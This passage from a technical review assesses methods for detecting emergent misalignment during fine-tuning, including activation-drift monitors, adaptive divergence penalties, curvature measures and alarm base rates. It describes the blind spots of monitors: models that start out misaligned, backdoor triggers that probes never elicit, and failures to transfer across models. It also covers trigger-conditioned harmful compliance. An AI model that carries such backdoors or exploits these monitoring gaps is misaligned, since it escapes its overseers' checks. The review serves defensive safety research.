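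During fine-tuning, the researchers ran each checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations and projected the average onto each of the seven directions. Subtracting the starting projections gives seven numbers, called the drift vector. For example, if the projection onto harmlessness falls from 4 to 2.5, the harmlessness entry is −1.5. To make models comparable, they divided each entry by the average length of the starting activations. If that length is 10, the harmlessness entry becomes −0.15.

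The last step predicts the misalignment rate from the drift vector. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model on calibration checkpoints, whose misalignment rates they had already measured. Their main version uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups checkpoints by their drift values and predicts that a new checkpoint will have the average rate of the calibration checkpoints in its group. The alarm fires when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

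The experiments used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each on 1,000 examples for two epochs, with three random seeds per dataset. The calibration datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, mathematics and a mixture containing some harmful requests. The test datasets were risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences. The test data gave 36 runs with 13 checkpoints each, and 217 of the 468 checkpoints were above the 6% threshold.

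| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, boosted trees | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven traits, linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total movement of activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Size of weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
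| Size of weight change, total | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The random forest missed four dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five safe ones. Total weight change did far worse, missing half of the dangerous checkpoints. Recording the weight change separately for each layer cut the misses to about a sixth, so which layers change seems to matter more than the total amount of change.

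The headline figures are probably a little too favourable. Random forests and boosted trees performed about equally well on the calibration data, so a developer relying on that data could reasonably have chosen boosted trees and had nearly six times as many false alarms. The sparse autoencoder's poor result is also weak evidence about persona features, because it had 256 features and little training data, while Wang and colleagues' autoencoder had 2.1 million features.

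### Whether the monitor responds to harm or only to training

In the main test, all 24 runs on financial advice and misinformation became dangerous, and all 12 runs on number sequences stayed safe. Training on number sequences barely changed the activations, so a monitor could separate the dangerous runs from the safe ones just by detecting that the model was learning to give any kind of advice.

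Nghiem and colleagues addressed this objection by training the same four models on stories about extreme sports. For each prompt, one answer endorsed reckless behaviour and the other was safety-conscious. The final misalignment rate ranged from 7.4% to 26.4% after the reckless stories and was at most 0.5% after the careful ones. In Llama, the careful stories produced 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. The monitor wrongly flagged two of the 216 safe checkpoints and missed six of the 96 dangerous ones.

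This is good evidence that it responds to the content of the answers. It worked less well on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues describe matching the prompts but don't mention matching the lengths of the answers, so the problem that Rao and colleagues found could still have contributed to the result.

The monitor's miss rate also depends on which directions it uses. With seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints in the main test, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%. Seven traits don't seem to be necessary, though. With honesty alone, the monitor missed 2.8%, but with harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness together it missed 29% (63 of 217), including every dangerous checkpoint from Llama.

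These results are evidence against reading the drift vector as a personality profile that shows honesty falling and power-seeking rising. The seven directions overlap, and the most useful ones differ between models. Nghiem and colleagues advise against treating them as separate tests of each trait.

The single direction that explains most of the drift (78.6% of the variation between final checkpoints) is also an imperfect guide to misalignment. It corresponds mainly to lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking. But in Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, though less far. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the direction but had misalignment rates of 4.0% and 29.2%. All seven numbers together distinguished the two runs.

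### When the alarm fires

Nghiem and colleagues report a mean lead time of 0.4 steps and a median of zero across the 24 dangerous runs. Individual lead times ranged from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so the four early alarms came one or two checkpoints before the onset, and the four late ones came one checkpoint after it.

The errors cluster by model and dataset. Three of the four early alarms came from Llama's three runs on financial advice, and the fourth came from a Qwen run on the same data. Three of the four late alarms came from Gemma's three runs on misinformation. The regression seems to give estimates that are slightly too high for Llama on financial advice and slightly too low for Gemma on misinformation. If the monitor could sometimes detect a change in advance, one would expect the early alarms to be spread across models.

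An overestimate is enough to produce an early alarm. Suppose the true misalignment rate is 2%, 4% and 8% at three successive checkpoints, and the regression always predicts 1.6 times the true rate. Its predictions are 3.2%, 6.4% and 12.8%, so the alarm fires at the second checkpoint, one checkpoint before the onset. The developer gets ten steps of warning, but could have had the same warning by testing behaviour with a threshold of 4%.

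The zero median follows from how Nghiem and colleagues built the monitor. They trained the regression to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint as the drift vector. That is a detection task, and a perfect solution to it has a lead time of exactly zero. The regression even learns to ignore early movement. Take a run like this:

| Step | Drift | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0% |
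| 20 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 10% |

If the calibration runs look the same, the regression learns to predict a rate of 0% from a drift of 0.2. It therefore gives no warning until step 40, although the activations have been drifting since step 10. So the reported lead times don't show whether activations change before behaviour does.

There are hints that they do. Drift grew for about 60 steps in the LoRA runs. The dangerous runs were above the threshold at an average of nine of their 13 checkpoints. If they stayed above it after crossing it, the average onset was at about step 40, when drift was still growing. But activations also drift in harmless runs, so early movement alone would cause false alarms.

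Nghiem and colleagues could test forecasting with the data they already have by keeping only checkpoints where the misalignment rate is still low and training the regression to predict the rate 20 steps later. The comparison should include the current misalignment rate and the step number as predictors. If the drift vector improved on those two, it would contain advance information about the later misalignment rate.

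The labels would need to be better, however. Nghiem and colleagues graded 72 answers per checkpoint, one for each question, whereas the standard test uses 400. At a true rate of 6%, the standard error is then about 2.8 percentage points. If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint crosses the threshold with five misaligned answers but not with four. A model with a true rate of 9% would count as safe about one time in five, and one with a rate of 3% would count as dangerous about one time in fifteen. A single answer can therefore move the onset by ten steps, as much as most of the reported leads and delays.

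With labels this noisy, an error rate of only 2% suggests that most checkpoints were either clearly safe or clearly misaligned, with few close to the threshold. That would make detection easier, but it would also mean that the test contains few examples from the period just before onset, which matters most for forecasting.

The monitor is still attractive as a detector because it needs only 115 prompts per checkpoint, with no generated answers and no judge model. A developer could run it often and do the full behavioural test only when it flags a checkpoint. However, nearly half of the checkpoints used to evaluate the monitor were dangerous, and a larger share of its alarms would be false where dangerous checkpoints are rare.

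### What the monitor needs to have seen

Most of the effort goes into calibration, because the developer must first produce misaligned models and measure their behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues tested how much calibration depends on having the right examples by leaving bad medical advice out of the calibration data and using it as the test. The monitor missed 85% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints and all of Qwen's and Gemma's.

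The problem seems to be a lack of dangerous examples rather than a lack of medical ones. When the monitor was calibrated without any of the three advice datasets but with the reckless sports stories, it missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When the sports stories were also left out, it missed 68.0%. That left Qwen and Gemma with no calibration checkpoints above the 6% threshold, and Llama with only three. A random forest predicts averages of the rates in its calibration data, so it can never raise an alarm if none of those rates is above 6%.

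A developer who has only ever fine-tuned safely has no misaligned checkpoints, and would have to create some deliberately to calibrate for a new kind of failure.

### Changes in model and training method

A calibrated monitor can also stop working when the training set-up changes. These are the results for the random forest:

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
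| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, calibrated on the smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, calibrated on itself | 16.4% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (14B), calibrated on the smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Trait prompts reworded by GPT-4.1 | 8.8% | 2.0% |

Full fine-tuning changes the timing as well as the scale. The drift was complete within about ten steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. Since the checkpoints were ten steps apart, the first measurement after the start already found the change finished. Any forecast would need measurements at nearly every step. (The Overlap Score had the opposite weakness, separating harmful data under full fine-tuning but not with LoRA.)

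Under full fine-tuning, the drift vector still ranked checkpoints well by danger, but the predicted rates were too low. Lowering the alarm level from 6% to 3.5% cut the misses to 8.9%, with 2.6% of safe checkpoints flagged. But Nghiem and colleagues found the 3.5% level by looking at the test results, which a developer wouldn't have in advance.

The results for the two larger models show that it is hard to predict whether a monitor will transfer. The monitor caught every dangerous checkpoint for Phi-4, which comes from a different family than any of the calibration models, but none for Qwen2.5-14B, even though it is a larger version of one of the calibration models.

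Long training runs cause false alarms because harmless drift builds up. In runs of 626 steps on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on movement along the main direction flagged about 69% of checkpoints, although misalignment stayed below 6% throughout. Adding the step number and also calibrating on a long harmless run reduced this to 0–2.8%, depending on the model. The new alarm still flagged every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice.

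The alarm's threshold left little margin for error, though. The alarm fires when its estimated probability of danger reaches 50%. At 40%, it would have flagged a quarter of Qwen's safe checkpoints, and at 60% it would have missed about a quarter of Llama's dangerous ones.

When fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor never fired, and recalibrating it didn't produce a usable alarm. One likely reason is that the drift vector measures distance from the starting point, and a model that starts out misaligned doesn't have to move. Comparing each checkpoint with an earlier version known to be safe might help, but many developers start from models that someone else has already fine-tuned and may not have such a version.

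### Using a risk score to restrain training

A risk score can also act on training directly instead of raising an alarm. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use one to decide how far the model may move away from its original behaviour. Their training loss combines the usual loss on the data with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers of the model being trained and those of a fixed reference model:

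loss = (1 − β)·(loss on the data) + β·(divergence from the reference model)

The weight β depends on a risk score s between 0 and 1:

β = β(min) + (β(max) − β(min))·s

With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a harmless batch with s = 0 gives β = 0.1, so the model mostly learns from the data. A batch with s = 0.75 gives β = 0.7, so the model mostly stays as it is.

One version of the score comes from a simple classifier that uses the reference model's activations on the prompt, before it generates an answer. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9. The other version uses a judge model to grade answers from both the reference model and the model in training.

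Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to about 97% in every model. The final rate was 1.7% to 9.1% with the adaptive penalty and 4.3% to 14.0% with a fixed constraint, so most of the protection came from having any constraint.

Adapting the penalty helped more when the training data mixed harmful and safe behaviour. In one test, models learned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. With the trigger, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.7% of requests after ordinary training, 21.0% with the fixed constraint and 3.7% with the adaptive one.

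The activation-based score rates the data rather than the training run, so it is not an early warning in the sense used for fine-tuning runs. Because it comes from a frozen model, a given prompt gets the same score at step 1 and step 200, however much the model in training has changed.

It would probably also miss the data that cause emergent misalignment, because the prompts are ordinary questions and the harm is in the answers, which the classifier never reads. In a related test that supports this concern, Goel and colleagues trained models to see themselves as absolutely obedient assistants, and the adaptive penalty reduced Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate only from 22.8% to 16.0%.

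The judge-based version is better able to detect a change during training because it grades the current model's answers. But it grades only answers to the training prompts, so it could miss harmful answers on other topics. Using the drift vector to set β instead would make the penalty depend on the model's activations on neutral prompts. The penalty could then increase as those activations began to shift, even if no single training example looked dangerous.

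## What training geometry can and cannot say about behaviour

Whether a signal raises an alarm or adjusts a penalty, it relies on inferring untested behaviour from measurements inside the network. Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training, offers a general reason to expect this inference to work. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) describes a chain from data to behaviour. Patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape, which guides the path of training. That path determines which computations form inside the model, and these determine how it responds to new inputs. A developer who understood every link could measure the landscape halfway through a run and predict the behaviour at the end.

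Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that AI alignment needs this understanding, and they accept that nobody has it yet. Some of their evidence comes from small transformers that learned linear regression from examples. Training first moved these models towards a simpler, general solution with a low learning coefficient, then to a memorised one with a higher coefficient, so geometry and behaviour changed together. They suggest that the same preference for simplicity could lead a model to a misaligned solution even when the data specify an aligned one.

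Two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, so they may behave differently on new inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this to argue that behavioural tests can't establish safety. But the curvature of the training loss is measured on the same training examples, so it may not distinguish the two networks either.

### One function, different curvatures

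Curvature depends on both the function a network computes and how its weights represent that function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should output 1 for an input of 1. Its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give ab = 1, so the two networks produce the same output for every input. Wherever ab = 1, the Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries of 1. Its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b², so the largest curvature is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second.

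The same trick works in large networks. A rectifier unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying the weights into it by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling to construct equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharp minima. They concluded that most definitions of flatness can't directly explain why a network generalises. LoRA can be rescaled in the same way, because multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the product BA unchanged.

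One reply is to use measures that don't change when the weights are rescaled. In the example, a developer could multiply each weight's own curvature by the square of that weight and add the results:

a²·b² + b²·a² = 2

This gives 2 for both networks. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure with this kind of invariance for full-sized networks. The learning coefficient has the same invariance. The strip of weights with a loss below ε is about 2√ε wide at (1, 1) and 0.28√ε wide at (10, 0.1). Both widths are proportional to ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is ½ at both points. Practical estimates may still differ, because the estimation method keeps the weights near a checkpoint by penalising ordinary distance, which depends on scale.

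| Weights (a, b) | Top curvature | Rescaled curvature | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | ½ |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 2 | ½ |

A simpler solution is to compare outputs. The review *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) points out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't depend on how the weights express a function, whereas flatness does. A developer can therefore avoid this dependence by measuring the divergence between two checkpoints' answers to fixed prompts.

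Even an invariant measure may not predict behaviour. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) describes three cases in two-layer networks. In the first, flatness provably guarantees generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and so do the networks found by algorithms that optimise for flatness. In the third, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, but those algorithms still find networks that generalise well. Which case applies depends on the data and the architecture.

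The rescaling objection is weaker for a monitor that follows a single run, because training doesn't usually jump between equivalent networks. Smooth gradient descent on the example keeps a² − b² constant, so it can't go from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1). But weight decay steadily shrinks this difference, so a network could slide along the bottom of the valley from (10, 0.1) almost to (1, 1). Its top curvature would fall fiftyfold with hardly any change in its output, and a monitor for critical slowing down would wrongly flag this as a loss of stability.

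### Curvature and the learning rate

Training settings also affect curvature. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that the top curvature often rises during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers around that value. They called this limit the edge of stability because plain gradient descent becomes unstable above it. If the developer lowers the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the limit rises from 200 to 2,000, and the curvature can rise tenfold without any change in the data.

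Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, found this pattern in language models. In transformers trained from scratch with AdamW, curvature fell while the learning rate rose to its maximum, levelled off while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate fell. They also measured curvature at checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. After a rapid early fall, curvature rose through the rest of pre-training and the stage that followed, while the learning rate was falling.

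They used a measure that is cheap enough for routine monitoring. For the update that the optimiser is about to make, they find the smallest learning rate η_c at which the loss would go up instead of down, and define

critical sharpness = 2/η_c

Finding η_c usually takes five or six loss calculations and doesn't require computing the Hessian. If the loss would start to rise at a learning rate of 0.004, the critical sharpness is 500.

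Batch size also affects the curvature of the loss. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models with 93 million and 170 million weights. Late in training, smaller batches led to wider valleys and larger batches to deeper ones. In their theory, this difference comes from the amount of noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Reducing that ratio sixteenfold gave nearly the same loss curve whether they changed the learning rate, the batch size or both. A developer who switches to larger batches halfway through a run could therefore see the curvature change for reasons unrelated to behaviour.

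These were long pre-training runs, but a 40-step fine-tuning run may end before curvature reaches the stability limit. The confound is also easy to control with a run on harmless data at the same learning rates and batch sizes, which shows how much the settings alone change the curvature.

### Measuring the loss on other data

Curvature is more informative when it describes a loss that the developer cares about. Kalra and colleagues took updates from the fine-tuning data but measured how large a step had to be before it raised the loss on other data. They tested this on OLMo-2 with mixtures of mathematics and general pre-training text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on general text was about ten times as sharp as the loss on other tasks, so even a small step could raise it. The measurements suggested that a mixture with about 70% general text would allow the largest safe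 learning rate.

They then trained models on a billion tokens of different mixtures. A mixture with about 60% general text, close to the predicted share, gave the best compromise between scores on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. This is good evidence that geometry measured before training can help predict behaviour afterwards. The geometry gives a data mixture and a learning rate, but not the step at which the model will start to forget.

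The method worked because Kalra and colleagues knew which abilities they wanted to preserve. To apply it to emergent misalignment, a developer could measure the loss on good answers to unrelated questions while taking updates from the narrow dataset. If anything larger than a tiny step raised that loss, the dataset would look risky. A harmless change in style might also raise the loss, so the developer would need to compare the result with updates from safe answers to the same requests.

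### When training loss is a good guide

Training runs with similar losses can produce similar behaviour if the model, dataset and training method stay the same. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared learning-rate schedules for training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score.

The largest such difference in alignment was 14.4 points out of 100 on 24 questions from a harmfulness benchmark, but only 1.5 points on all 320 questions, so most of the apparent difference was probably sampling noise. On the full set, training loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84, meaning that lower loss tended to accompany worse alignment. A developer who already knows that a dataset causes misalignment could therefore use training loss to estimate how far the misalignment has progressed.

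Training loss can rank runs on one harmful dataset without showing whether a new dataset is harmful. This is consistent with the results of Nghiem and colleagues, whose loss-based monitor missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints when they tested it across several datasets. Loss also falls when a model learns harmless material, and the same loss can represent different amounts of learning on different datasets.

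*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also tests whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict its answers afterwards. The researchers measured each test prompt's activations along 150 random directions, then used them in a regression to predict the alignment scores after fine-tuning. The regression explained only 20–50% of the variation between prompts, and fitting it required scores from prompts that the researchers had already tested on the fine-tuned model. It might help a developer choose which prompts to watch, but it doesn't predict when the model's answers to them will change.

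### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

Changing the training method can alter behaviour even when the dataset stays the same. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. After rank-32 LoRA, 3.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The difference appeared with all four random seeds.

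They measured the cosine between the change in activations and each of two directions. One runs from the base model, which has had only pre-training, to the instruct model. The other, the persona direction, is a persona vector for misalignment. A cosine of 1 means the activations moved exactly along the direction, and −1 means they moved exactly the opposite way.

| Measure | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
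|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Movement along the base-to-instruct direction | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.75 to −0.80 |
| Movement along the persona direction | +0.11 | −0.10 |

Both models moved back towards the base model to a similar degree, as did models trained on secure code, so an alarm based on that direction would not have distinguished them. Total distance would have been misleading for comparing the methods. Activations moved 1.75 times as far under full fine-tuning as with rank-1 LoRA, but the rank-1 model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time.

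Several differences between the runs could explain this result, and Drake and Eberstadt checked some of them. Full fine-tuning used twice the learning rate, so the two models may have reached different training losses. But it still produced almost no misalignment at other learning rates and with up to three passes through the data. Models trained on code also tend to answer in code, which can hide misalignment. In the code-specialised version of the model, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of prose answers from about a quarter to 88%, but misaligned answers remained below 2%.

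Full fine-tuning is not generally safer. Training Qwen2.5-32B this way on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned, and Wang and colleagues produced misalignment in GPT-4o by fully fine-tuning it on insecure code. A developer who calibrates a monitor on one fine-tuning method therefore can't assume that the same data will have the same effect under another.

The persona direction distinguished the two methods, but it has limits as a general measure of harm. Drake and Eberstadt needed misaligned answers from LoRA models to find the direction for insecure code. In a smaller Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, pushing activations away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate from 24% to 50%, while random pushes of the same size gave 16–19%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the push by relying more heavily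 on the persona. Movement away from the persona direction during training is therefore not always a sign of safety.

A related measurement did much better. For each finished fully fine-tuned model, they calculated how strongly the training loss changed when they pushed the activations along the persona direction:

| Training data | Slope of loss along the persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
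| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The slope ranked the four datasets correctly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. It also did better than a rating of how openly harmful the data were, which ranked extreme sports first. This supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion that training amplifies a harmful persona because it helps the model fit the data. But there are only four datasets, and the slopes come from finished models, so this is not yet a test of forecasting.

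### When the landscape stays the same

Behaviour can also change while the geometry appears stable. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions and compared their losses before and after. The correlation was 0.85 to 0.99 on harmful content and −0.47 to 0.86 on other kinds of data. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the structure behind safety largely intact.

Losses can change even when their values before and after fine-tuning are highly correlated. Suppose that three harmful texts have losses of 8, 9 and 10 per token before fine-tuning, and 5, 6 and 7 afterwards. The correlation is exactly 1, although each token has become about 20 times as likely on average. In Llama-3-8B, the average loss on harmful content fell only from 8.54 to 8.09. If these are averages per token, a 20-token text whose loss fell by that amount became about 8,000 times as likely, though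 its initial probability was extremely low.

Their measure of curvature has the same limitation. They calculated the loss on a grid around each model, estimated the curvature at every point, and took

structural difference = (1 − |correlation of the two curvature patterns|) × 100%

The difference was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. But doubling the curvature everywhere would give a difference of 0%, and so would reversing its sign everywhere, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. The grid also covers only two directions in a model with billions of weights.

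A pattern this stable would make a poor early warning signal. A monitor should track the actual losses on harmful and safe answers, which can change even when their ranking does not.

### Behaviour that the data never elicit

A measurement on one set of inputs may contain no information about behaviour on others. The probe-set problem is one form of this, and a hidden trigger, such as a rare phrase that switches on harmful behaviour, makes it as severe as possible. Take a model with the output

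ax + wt

where x is an ordinary input and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight w controls the triggered behaviour. If every probe has t = 0, the output doesn't depend on w. The loss has no slope or curvature in w, and the entries for w in the Fisher information matrix are all zero. A safe model with w = 0 and a dangerous one with w = 5 therefore give the same reading on any signal computed from those probes.

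The training data may provide more evidence. If six of 6,000 training examples contain the trigger and the batch size is eight, at most six of the 750 batches will produce a gradient for w. A monitor that records every batch could detect them, but one that records every tenth batch would probably miss most or all of them. Once training ends, the developer can see from the weights that w has moved, but not what it does. In a real network, ordinary inputs and triggers share many weights, so learning a trigger may also change how the model handles ordinary prompts, but the change may be too small to detect.

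A signal and a behavioural test can also agree because both miss the same thing. When Drake and Eberstadt added an instruction to the training prompts, presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, the misalignment rate on plain questions fell from 4.75% to 0% and movement along the persona direction almost disappeared. The model may not have become misaligned, or it might still misbehave when questions resemble the training prompts, as Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4.1 did. If neither the behavioural test nor the activation probes included such questions, their agreement would not show which explanation is right.

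Behavioural tests have the same blind spot, so this is not a reason to rely on them alone. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possible three-word triggers, far too many to test. Developers can search the training data for unusual phrases or formats to include in the probes, but only if they have access to it.

### Studying only the runs that changed

Most tests of early warning signals start with a known change and look back for a signal. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings warned ecologists that this risks the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats the chance that an innocent person matches the evidence as the chance that a matching person is innocent. If one person in 10,000 matches and the city has a million people, about 100 innocent people will match, so the match alone is weak evidence of guilt.

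Ecologists who study collapsed lakes can learn how often a warning signal came before a collapse, but someone managing a healthy lake needs to know how often the signal is followed by one. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that changed state purely by chance, without losing stability. When they selected the cases that had changed state, common warning signals gave too many false positives.

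Suppose a stable system fluctuates around zero and changes state whenever it passes 3. Its last measurements before one change might be 0.2, −0.4, 0.5, 1.1, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.1. Their variance is high, and each is close to the one before, as critical slowing down predicts. But the system had to pass 3 for the change to happen, so choosing this series because it ended in a change also selected the apparent warning.

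Looking back at fine-tuning runs creates a similar risk. Suppose a signal spikes at random, once every 50 steps on average. The chance of at least one spike in the 40 steps before an onset is 55%. If researchers try five unrelated signals like this, the chance that at least one spike appears to be a warning is 98%. Xu's experiments show why runs without a change matter, since the commutator defect also grew in networks that never generalised.

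Boettiger and Hastings note that replicated experiments avoid the selection problem, and fine-tuning runs are easy to repeat.

### How rare changes affect an alarm

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, with 1.8% misses and 2.0% false alarms, shows how much the rarity of dangerous checkpoints matters. A dangerous checkpoint is therefore about 49 times as likely to set it off as a safe one, since 98.2/2.0 = 49. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by that number:

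odds after an alarm = odds before × 49

In the test, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, so the odds that a checkpoint was dangerous were 46 to 54 before an alarm. After an alarm, they were about 42 to 1, so about 98% of the alarms were correct. If only 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, the odds would start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 1 to 2 after an alarm, so only about a third of the alarms would be correct.

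| Dangerous checkpoints | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 46% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

These figures assume that the error rates stay the same on a developer's own models and data. They are also uncertain, because the false-alarm rate comes from five errors on 251 safe checkpoints. If the errors were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.6%. If 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, between about 18% and 60% of alarms would then be correct. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

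The monitor can save a lot of testing even if only a third of its alarms are correct. Among 10,000 checkpoints with 100 dangerous ones, it would raise about 296 alarms and miss about two dangerous checkpoints. Running the full behavioural test only after an alarm would take about 3% of the work of testing every checkpoint. But if each alarm automatically stopped training, two out of three stops would be unnecessary.

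A developer who wants to stop runs automatically needs to know the false-alarm rate per run, because each checkpoint is another chance for a false alarm. None of the 12 harmless runs in the main test set off the alarm, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 22% per run. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 harmless runs without a false alarm.
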